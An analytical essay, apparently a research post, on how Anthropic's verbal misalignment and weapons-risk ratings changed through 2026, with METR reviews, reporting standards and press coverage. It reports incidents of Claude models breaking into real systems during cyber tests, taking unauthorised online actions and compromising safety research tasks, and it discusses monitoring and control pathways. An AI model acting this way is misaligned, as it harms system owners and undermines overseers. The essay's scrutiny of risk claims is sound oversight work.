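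Neither scale suits catastrophes very well, because their lowest terms are too broad. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both a 1% chance and a one-in-a-million chance. The difference hardly matters for tomorrow's weather, but for a global disaster it could decide whether a company should train the model at all.

### The misalignment rating from October 2025 to August 2026

Anthropic used "very low" in four successive assessments of the risk from misaligned models before it changed the rating to "low".

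| Date | Main models covered | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | "very low" |
| 14 August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2 | "low" |

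The October wording, "not fully negligible", comes from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which the company wrote as practice for later obligations. The missing "fully" in "not negligible" does not imply that the risk increased, because METR used the shorter phrase for the same conclusion on the day the pilot report came out. The longer phrase does sound slightly more reassuring, since it suggests a risk almost too small to matter.

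Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 the same rating in a separate sabotage report in February as in the company-wide risk report. In the company-wide report, it based the rating on its belief that the model did not consistently pursue any dangerous goals and was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. Below the table of ratings, Anthropic summed up all four of its priority risks as "low", although it had rated three of them "very low" in some form. It thus used "low" both for one level on the scale and for everything at or below that level. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) omits the "very" and gives the sabotage rating as low but not negligible.

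A rating of "very low" can cover different levels of risk. In April, Anthropic thought the risk had gone up with Mythos Preview but still rated it "very low". It added that it would have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low, and that it saw an achievable path to improvement. Three days later, it narrowed two reassuring statements without changing the rating. According to the changelog in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic clarified that some of the paragraphs making these points concerned only failures like those it had found in Mythos Preview, not every future alignment risk, and that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system.

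The July rating for Opus 5 dropped the comparison, so a reader can't tell from the words whether Anthropic placed the model above or below Mythos Preview.

In August, Anthropic attributed the change to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the two disclosures. On 30 July, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems because an outside firm's test environment was wrongly connected to the internet. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems it had described in earlier system cards: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm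 in pursuit of a narrow task.

The August report assesses Anthropic's models as of 15 July but uses information from two later disclosures. This was right, because the incidents were evidence about models already in use. A rating therefore describes a risk as Anthropic understood it when it wrote the report, and it can change even if the models don't.

The February and August ratings also cover slightly different risks. In February, Anthropic counted harm that a model causes "inadvertently", including through innocent mistakes in high-stakes settings. The August threat model leaves out honest mistakes, as Mowshowitz notes, but it counts "significantly harmful" outcomes, whereas the February text required catastrophic ones. The first change narrows the definition and the second broadens it, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how the February models would have been rated under the August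 definition.

Mowshowitz objects to leaving out mistakes, citing recent failures at OpenAI in which models did most of their damage, including to the training process, as a side effect of pursuing something else.

### How the August argument works

In the August report, Anthropic defines risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned models that its safeguards fail to prevent. It considers how much harm unintentional misalignment could cause through eight broad pathways, such as distorting safety research or escaping the company's control. It then adds the risk from unlisted pathways and from deliberately engineered misalignment.

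For the listed pathways, Anthropic distinguishes known misalignment, which it has reason to think exists, from unknown misalignment that could be severe. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, appearing across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, appearing only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each of these kinds, the expected harm is a product:

expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

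Anthropic fills in the factors with words.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No level given | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, for probability and harm together | Included in the probability column | Low |

The formula is useful even without numbers because Anthropic has to say which factor makes each kind of risk small, and critics can then challenge that factor. Known misalignment is common, so Anthropic has to argue that it does little harm. The argument about pervasive misalignment depends almost entirely on its being improbable.

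Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". He argues that if such misalignment existed, it would have gone unnoticed through training and testing, so Anthropic would be badly wrong about its models and its safeguards would probably fail too. He concedes that "somewhat likely" isn't a strong claim.

He also doubts Anthropic's argument that a harmful plan would probably fail because the model would have to try many times and monitoring would catch at least one attempt. Anthropic did not notice the unintended internet access in its own cyber tests until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. This is a good objection to the claim that monitoring would catch problems promptly, but a weaker one to the claim that Anthropic would catch them eventually. Eventual detection may be enough when the harm can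 be undone.

Anthropic discusses unlisted pathways in less detail. It argues that it has thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and has covered the possibilities it can think of. Mowshowitz accepts that the eight listed pathways are a sensible set, but he doesn't accept that ruling them out rules out everything else. Anthropic built its defences with those eight in mind, so success against them is poor evidence about a danger it didn't expect.

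### What happens when the factors are words

To combine verbal probabilities, readers need to know roughly what numbers the words stand for. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to happen, and each is "unlikely" given that the previous ones have happened. On the Directive 203 scale, the chance of all three is between 0.8% (0.20³) and about 9% (0.45³). On the IPCC scale, it is between 0 and about 4% (0.33³).

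The range under Directive 203 is very wide, from below "almost no chance" to 9%, which is well inside "very unlikely". A 9% chance would be intolerable for most catastrophes, so the product of three probabilities can be too high even when each is described in reassuring terms.

The same exercise suggests that Anthropic doesn't use its words as intelligence analysts do. It considers unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", which under Directive 203 would mean a 5–20% chance. If "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means that safeguards would prevent 60% of the harm, multiplying that chance by the remaining 40% gives 2–8%. That is too high to call "very low" if the harm were a global catastrophe. Anthropic presumably has a much smaller probability in mind, or expects less harm, but readers can't tell which.

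Multiplying probabilities is also valid only if each one takes the others into account. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic acknowledges many of its other claims would fail if models had strong covert capabilities. If three protections each have a 20% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, all three fail 0.8% of the time. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has covert capabilities, and that all three protections fail if it does. Each protection can still have a 20% chance of failing overall, but the chance that all three fail is now about 10%, more than twelve times as high.

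Anthropic supports its claim that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make the problem "unlikely", while deliberately misaligned test models and the details of training each make it "somewhat unlikely". Multiplying these probabilities would be wrong because they come from separate reasons for the same conclusion. The combined rating depends on how much each reason adds to the others.

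Suppose someone starts with a probability of 50%, and each line of evidence alone would halve the odds, lowering the probability to 33%. Four independent lines would lower the odds to 1 to 16, or a probability of about 6%. That would justify moving from "unlikely" to "very unlikely" on the IPCC scale. But if all four depended on the assumption that Anthropic would notice pervasive misalignment, they would add little to one another, and the probability would stay closer to 33%. The evidence from earlier models does depend on this assumption, and the alignment assessment depends on it at least in part.

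### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's claims about the listed pathways led it to assess the risk as "very low", and it believed its arguments "likely still support" that level. But it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Axios and other outlets opened their coverage with the change.

Raising a rating because of uncertainty makes sense when the rating describes expected harm. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that its argument is sound, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if it is sound and 1 in 100 if it is flawed. The overall chance is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1 in 900. Most of this risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so an incident that reduces confidence in the argument should raise the rating even if the argument still looks right.

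The incidents were evidence about how well Anthropic understands and contains its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) therefore draws too sharp a contrast when it describes the change as reflecting uncertainty rather than new evidence.

One word now covers both the estimated risk and the confidence in the estimate, which makes the rating ambiguous. "Low" could mean that Anthropic is fairly sure the risk is moderately small, or that it expects a tiny risk but worries about being wrong. The first calls for more safeguards and the second for more investigation. Directive 203 bars analysts from combining a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, and the IPCC has separate terms for confidence. Anthropic itself separated the two in February, when it rated the threat from novel weapons as "low risk, but with substantial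 uncertainty", and the same wording would have suited the August rating.

Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which is one part of the total, as "low". As Mowshowitz points out, a total can't be lower than one of its parts, so the overall rating had to be at least "low" even before accounting for uncertainty. Perhaps Anthropic was using "low" for this part in the general sense that includes "very low", as it did in the February summary. If so, the ambiguity affects the argument as well as its presentation.

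Mowshowitz agrees with the final rating. He would have chosen "low" even if he had accepted every claim, because so much depends on whether Anthropic's model of the problem is right.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic let Claude review the draft with access to internal documents, and the review described the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Without numbers, it is hard to know what they disagreed about, because two executives who both put the risk at 1 in 1,000 could still argue over whether to call it "low" or "very low".

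### The case for words over numbers

A developer has good reasons to hesitate before publishing a numerical risk estimate. There are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, and the estimate depends on judgements about models that nobody fully understands. A figure such as 0.3% would suggest more precision than the estimate has. Journalists would quote it without its assumptions, and readers would treat a later change to 0.4% as news. Similarly, IPCC guidance reserves likelihood terms for findings that can be supported with a quantified estimate.

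This is a strong argument against giving an exact figure, but a weaker one against giving a range. Anthropic could define "very low" as, for example, less than 1 in 1,000 and "low" as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Staff would still have to guess, but they already do when they choose between the two words. With a stated range, readers could see how rough the guess is instead of each having to assume a range of their own.

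Anthropic attaches no number to "negligible", "very low" or "low" in its February table of ratings or in its August claims. To define the words, it would also have to say what the probability refers to. If a model has a 1% chance of committing sabotage, and that sabotage would raise the risk of a global catastrophe from 2% to 3%, the possibility of sabotage adds only 1 in 10,000 to the chance of catastrophe. Anthropic could be calling either the 1% or the 1 in 10,000 "very low".

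The meaning of a rating also depends on how long a period it covers. A 1% risk in every six months adds up to nearly 10% over five years (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Anthropic expected to publish a risk report every three to six months, so readers could be reassured by each "low" rating while the total risk became large.

A developer that publishes a 1-in-200 chance of catastrophe also has to explain why that risk is acceptable. A company might understandably prefer words for that reason, but everyone else has reason to want the number because it would require the company to give that explanation.

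### A rating that Anthropic revised six months later

In August, Anthropic also revised its February rating for help with known chemical and biological weapons. It had rated that risk "very low but not negligible", and it now assesses the risk in February as "low". Anthropic made the change after discovering that some of its safeguards had not been running, although no test score had changed.

The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Many of the vendors that vetted the contractors could not have screened out even the relatively unskilled attackers that CB-1 describes.

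In the February report, Anthropic listed real-time classifiers first among the protections for its stronger models. That was accurate for ordinary customers, but the company "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so the rating covered less than readers would have assumed.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan everything the contractors and other users of the platforms had written in the affected period. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the 378 test transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

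That is fairly good evidence that nobody used the gap for a long, obvious weapons project. Its strength depends on how often Sonnet 5 would miss a harmful conversation, especially one that someone had tried to make look innocent.

It made sense to raise the February rating even though Anthropic found no harm, because a risk can be higher than people thought even if nothing goes wrong. Anthropic also concluded more broadly that there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It reasoned the same way in its misalignment rating, where a mistake in one place reduced its confidence elsewhere. This reasoning is also a good reason to doubt any "very low" rating that depends on a safeguard whose coverage nobody has recently checked.

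### What METR agreed with

METR has reviewed Anthropic's misalignment assessments several times, each time broadly accepting the rating while criticising parts of the argument. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, by the October 2025 pilot report's lead author, says that METR and an internal review team disputed some details and framings but agreed that the risk was very low. METR had access to an unredacted version of the report and could request information from many parts of the company.

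In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and agreed with its risk rating of "very low but not negligible", but considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed most with the alignment assessment, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It recommended deeper investigation of both test recognition and hidden misaligned reasoning.

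METR admitted that it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Public use is useful evidence about common, visible failures, but it is much less useful for detecting a model that would misbehave only in rare, high-stakes situations. This evidence also isn't available for Model 2, which is unreleased.

An absence of known incidents can also mislead. The fourth cyber incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic did not find it until August. It happened in a test before the model's release, so METR's statement about public use was still correct. However, both METR and Anthropic assessed the model without knowing about a relevant incident.

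METR's review of the August misalignment argument came out on 20 October. Jurkovic and colleagues called the review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They had begun before Anthropic gave METR staff much wider access to the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. Reviewers who have only the report can find gaps in its reasoning, but not facts that Anthropic left out or didn't know, such as a safeguard that wasn't running.

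METR's repeated agreement with Anthropic's ratings carries some weight, because METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's arguments and could have rejected the ratings too. METR did disagree with Anthropic about AI research, where it accepted that the risk was low but thought the company had plausibly crossed its threshold. But two organisations can agree on an undefined word and still disagree about the risk. Kent's colleagues all approved "serious possibility", though the chances they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%. Anthropic could mean 1 in 10,000 by "very low" and METR 1 in 200, and their published conclusions would be identical. If METR gave its own range in its next review, readers could see whether it agrees with Anthropic about the size of the risk.

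## Checks on whether the published evidence supports the conclusion

Researchers have designed several checklists for examining system cards. These are good for finding what a developer has left out, but none includes a grade for whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Judging that requires a reviewer who can see the unpublished evidence and is free to publish a disagreement, and the terms developers offer outside reviewers vary widely.

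### STREAM's criteria for interpreting results

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, has 28 criteria in six groups. Researchers from GovAI, METR, SecureBio and Stanford, among others, wrote it after consulting 23 experts, some of them from AI companies. Five of the groups cover individual tests: their relevance to a threat, their construction and grading, the elicitation, the model's performance, and the baseline. The sixth covers the step from results to conclusion, and a developer can meet it once for a whole card. It asks for five things:

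1. Overall conclusions about the model's capabilities or risk, connected to the evidence. Stein-Perlman found this connection missing from most of the 2025 reports.
2. Conditions that would falsify the conclusions, and whether the developer registered them in advance. Anthropic registered cut-offs before its trial of Claude Opus 4.5, though only for that one test.
3. Predictions about performance in the near future. Readers can compare these with the next card and learn how well the developer understands its own models.
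4. The time that staff had to interpret the results before deployment. Evaluation teams often work to tight commercial schedules, which makes mistakes more likely.
5. Any notable disagreements over what the results mean. Senior people at Anthropic disagreed about moving its misalignment rating to "low", and readers would understand the rating better if they knew what the disagreement was about.

The second criterion is the most demanding. If no result could have changed a conclusion, the conclusion doesn't depend on the tests, however many the card describes.

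STREAM grades only the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests or the developer's interpretation of the results. A card can therefore meet the first criterion by stating a weak argument clearly. Clear reporting is still useful because it lets readers see that the argument is weak.

### How three reports from 2025 compared

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have written them to fit it.

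For most tests, two of the three analysts independently marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and sent the results to the companies for comment. The three had also helped write STREAM, so they knew exactly what each criterion meant but were not the best people to notice if one was unimportant.

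Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met at best, and seven were met by none. Individual tests met far fewer. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. The best-documented test in the Claude 4 report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

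Each company could fill some of these gaps by reporting what the others already report. On the Virology Capabilities Test, only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, but it left out the human experts' score, which OpenAI and Anthropic both gave. The benchmark's own paper gives some of the other missing details, such as the number of questions.

The gaps common to all three reports are harder to close. None included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusions. OpenAI had "indicative thresholds" for internal use but did not publish them. Anthropic published cut-offs for individual tests but not how the results would combine into a higher or lower verdict. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish in advance an indicative, non-binding set of results that would signal a substantial increase in risk. This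 seems a modest request, since it leaves developers free to use their judgement.

Reed and colleagues give an example of how an omitted detail can change what a reader concludes. The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with older Gemini models. When they added human scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. On the virology test, however, the experts had taken a harder version.

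In the o3 report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test with one correct answer per question. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, which requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden a real improvement. OpenAI had disclosed the format but not how it might affect the comparison, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation when the report came out.

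The comparison covers three reports from one spring, and Reed and colleagues think that reporting has become more detailed over time.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

A checklist can establish whether a result appears in a card, but not whether the summary gives it the right emphasis. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, also examined emphasis when it analysed the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. CAISS did not test the models themselves, which Anthropic had temporarily withdrawn because of a US export-control directive.

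CAISS found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, very large computing budgets, or settings that the public API doesn't offer. OpenAI and Google had similar problems. Anthropic gave more information than either company about how its models compared with competitors' models and about contamination (test questions appearing in a model's training data). But it had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

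The most serious criticism, from CAISS, is that the card played down results that got worse. The UK AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test it. The model and its safeguards also blocked fewer prompt injections, and its handling of self-harm risks declined. Anthropic reported all of this in the card, but CAISS thought it did so quietly, under a reassuring headline, and called this the clearest sign that the card made the model look better than the evidence shows.

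The sevenfold increase is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, but it is relevant to a conclusion about alignment, and a reader of the headline would not expect it. CAISS found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and considers the problem common among the leading developers.

CAISS also objected to a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. This affects verification as well as customers, because an outsider who tried to check Anthropic's scores could get lower ones and have no way of knowing whether the safeguard was responsible.

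### Audit cards and Evaluation Cards

STREAM focuses on how testers ran a test, and two other projects add information about who tested and who reported. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every evaluation report describe the evaluators, the scope, the methods, the access and resources, the integrity of the process, and any independent review. "Integrity" covers how the developer or evaluator arranged the work, including who chose the evaluators and who paid them. The report should also justify its choices and state its assumptions and limitations.

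Each of 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 received a score on every item, with 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The reports averaged 1.25 on scope and 1.15 on methods, but only 0.35 on access and 0.15 on integrity. On integrity, three reports gave minimal information about selection and payment, and the other 17 gave none. Those 17 included METR's three reports and the UK institute's three, so the omission doesn't seem limited to companies with something to hide.

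*EVALUATION CARDS* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, June 2026) presents a system that automatically collects published results, about 102,000 for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The system shows whether outsiders could rerun a test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable.

In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Among 181 groups of results where several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 contained scores that differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the threshold ignores sampling error. No benchmark record linked to a preregistered plan, which is the information that would help most with STREAM's falsification criterion.

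Evaluation Cards deliberately assign no grades and set no pass marks. Ghosh and colleagues want readers to see the choices made in reporting a score, and don't address whether the score is good enough for any particular purpose. Even if a 58% score on a virology test is perfectly documented, someone still has to decide whether a model with that score is safe to release.

### What reviewers may see and publish

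Outside reviewers can help with that decision if developers let them see enough. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, explains why the company offered METR "employee-like access". Some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so Anthropic shows it to evaluators, who publish their reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that six METR employees got company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over publication. These terms are better than those for METR's review of the August misalignment argument, because Anthropic had the right to block that review.

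On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors for the pilot. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, also describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but considers Altman's commitment unmet.

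| Reviewer | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can require certain redactions but can't veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

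Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them and whether anyone would notice. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

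To contradict a published conclusion, a reviewer first needs the right to publish unfavourable findings. Apollo's agreement protects this right directly by ruling out redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable. Anthropic's lack of a veto also protects it. Protection is weakest for findings about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce's findings about such a model contradicted one of OpenAI's conclusions, Transluce could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted findings, but not the public.

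A reviewer also needs to be able to explain what it could not see. Transluce will disclose which access requests OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected Transluce's conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI could keep an employee's awkward remark out of a report by declining to attest to it, but Apollo could disclose that OpenAI had declined.

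A careful reader can find a gap in an argument without deep access. METR (2026) publicly rejected Anthropic's February argument about AI research after a document review, even though it accepted the risk rating. But contradicting a factual claim usually takes access to the facts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* recounts that METR could criticise the public phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" only because it had read the private report.

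A developer can withhold most of the key evidence even without a veto, as Anthropic did in METR's investigation of the pace of research at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews with staff and could still publish how much its benchmark estimate depended on its methods. Its main figure was 1.9 times the earlier pace, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. That range is wide enough for readers to see that the analysis doesn't settle the matter, even though they can't redo it.

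A committee of the British parliament asked for the missing material in November. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, repeating the company's concern about speeding up other developers. White accepts that withholding the material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

When redactions are unavoidable, a reviewer can still judge them. METR (2026) read the unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the start that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. A developer can add such a statement with almost no effort, and it lets readers know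 whether the published argument is complete.

Neither METR at Anthropic nor Transluce at OpenAI took payment for this work, although the companies covered computing costs. Anthropic also wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. Financial independence removes one source of pressure, but reviewers still depend on developers for access. Transluce hopes for broader access in early 2027 but hasn't yet settled the terms with OpenAI, which gives it some reason to avoid a quarrel. A developer could reduce that pressure by agreeing to the next review before the reviewer reports on the first.

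### Secrecy, cost and complete paperwork

Developers can reasonably reply that publishing details of biological tests could help attackers. STREAM lets a developer withhold a hazardous detail, show it to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about it. Reed and colleagues gave credit for omissions handled this way. They also suggest publishing an example question with the pathogen's name removed.

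Secrecy is a strong reason to withhold test questions and some elicitation methods, but a much weaker reason to withhold how long staff had to interpret the results, whether they disagreed, or which score would have changed the verdict. Outside attestation requires readers to trust the attesting body instead of the developer, so they need to know who chose it and who paid it. Staufer and colleagues found that almost nobody reported those facts.

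The work required is a stronger objection to embedded review than to fuller reporting. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, and Anthropic published at least two system cards in that time. No evaluator could review every release so closely. People who already know the answers can meet most of STREAM's interpretation criteria in a few sentences. Ghosh and colleagues warn that forms which evaluators fill in by hand duplicate work and have rarely caught on, which is why they automated theirs. But evaluators would still have to write down any falsification condition before software could extract it.

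The risk that readers will mistake complete documentation for sound evidence is harder to address. A developer could meet every STREAM criterion when documenting a saturated test, and the result would still be useless for showing that a model is safe. Audit cards have the same weakness by design, because a report can get full marks for review without having been reviewed, as long as it discloses and justifies this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions data as a reason for more transparency, but a developer could also meet its reporting criteria with false data.

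Poor documentation doesn't make a conclusion false, either, as METR's verdict on the February report shows. So a completeness score is best used to decide whether a conclusion is ready for review. It shouldn't appear in a headline as a safety score, and a developer shouldn't cite it as one.

### Rewriting a vague conclusion

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra worries that it is therefore premature to talk about auditing such claims.

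A good example is Anthropic's explanation that Claude Sonnet 4's gains were "more modest" and did not approach the level of concern. A reader can't check this without knowing which test mattered most or what level was concerning. Anthropic's own uplift trial supplies enough numbers for a more definite version:

> Claude Sonnet 4 keeps the older protections. Our decisive test was a two-day planning trial with 8–10 people per group. People using the model scored 1.70 times as high as people with only the internet, with a 95% range of 0.95 to 3.0. Our cut-off for acceptable risk is 2.8, so the trial does not exclude a ratio above it. We will repeat the trial with 28 people per group and apply the stronger protections unless the whole range falls below 2.8.

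The choice of this trial as the decisive test and the promise in the last sentence are illustrative. The range is calculated with the logarithmic method, taking Anthropic's plus-or-minus figures as half-widths of 95% intervals.

The new version is less reassuring than the original. A range that reaches 3.0 can't establish that the model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold, as Anthropic's policy then required for the older protections. If Anthropic relied instead on expert probing or other tests, it should name them in the conclusion and state what finding would have led to the opposite decision.

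The larger trial would allow a firmer conclusion. If the true ratio is 1.70 and people's scores vary as much as before, groups of about 22 to 28 participants would give an 80% chance that the whole range falls below 2.8. That is nearly three times as many participants as Anthropic had.

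## How journalists report the conclusions

Journalists who covered Anthropic's August 2026 risk report mostly quoted its ratings correctly, but some misstated what a rating applied to or attached a quotation to the wrong claim. A reader could therefore learn that a risk had gone from "very low" to "low" without learning which risk.

Anthropic's own summary is a useful standard for judging news coverage. In the September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it now assesses "the risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very low", and that this reflects its increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. A news story changes the claim if it omits that the rating is for catastrophic harm or that the new rating reflects increased uncertainty.

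### Four stories about one report

Anthropic published the report on Friday 14 August. Axios covered it the same day, as did the business technology site SiliconANGLE and the financial news service Benzinga. The Next Web followed on Saturday afternoon.

| Outlet | Opening | Account of the new "low" rating |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | Anthropic has no plan to release Model 2 | The most serious risks are "still low — but not as low" as before |
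| SiliconANGLE | Anthropic has a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 | A low chance of "smaller hazards" |
| Benzinga | Models show early signs of speeding up research | A cautious choice made because of uncertainty |
| The Next Web | Bioweapon filters were off for eleven months | A low estimate of catastrophic harm, and not the most serious news |

The line in Axios gives both the level and the direction of the change. The headline, which begins "Anthropic sees AI risks rising", is less careful. Anthropic believed its arguments would probably still support "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less sure of them. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) includes this explanation. Axios and SiliconANGLE left it out and attributed the change to the recent incidents, so their readers would probably conclude that the models had become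 more dangerous.

Axios also put an accurate quotation in the wrong context, an error that checking the wording alone would not catch. After describing Model 2, it quoted Anthropic as being "less confident in this assessment" than before, as if the assessment were of that model. Benzinga and SiliconANGLE both place the remark in Anthropic's assessment of automated AI research, where the company was judging whether the pace of progress had doubled.

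Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. The report doesn't include this information. Without it, readers might assume that Anthropic was holding the model back because it was dangerous. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, presents the danger as Anthropic's disclosed reason. The OECD warns that such entries don't represent its official views.

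The assumption could still be partly true. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic may have specialised Model 2 for internal work, but may also consider it too dangerous to release or worry about helping competitors. Anthropic's statement to Axios describes its usual practice and doesn't rule out these other reasons. But journalists shouldn't report an outsider's guess about motives as something the company disclosed.

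### How a catastrophic risk became a "smaller hazard"

The most serious error is in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The article describes "Threat Model 1" as catastrophic harms such as help with biological weapons, and "Threat Model 2" as smaller hazards, in particular an AI model that tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic raised its risk rating for Threat Model 2.

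Anthropic's heading for the tampering scenario is "Autonomy Threat Model 1: Misalignment in High-Stakes Settings", so that scenario comes first, and weapons have a separate section. Anthropic also used the label "Autonomy threat model 1" in February, when it called the scenario sabotage.

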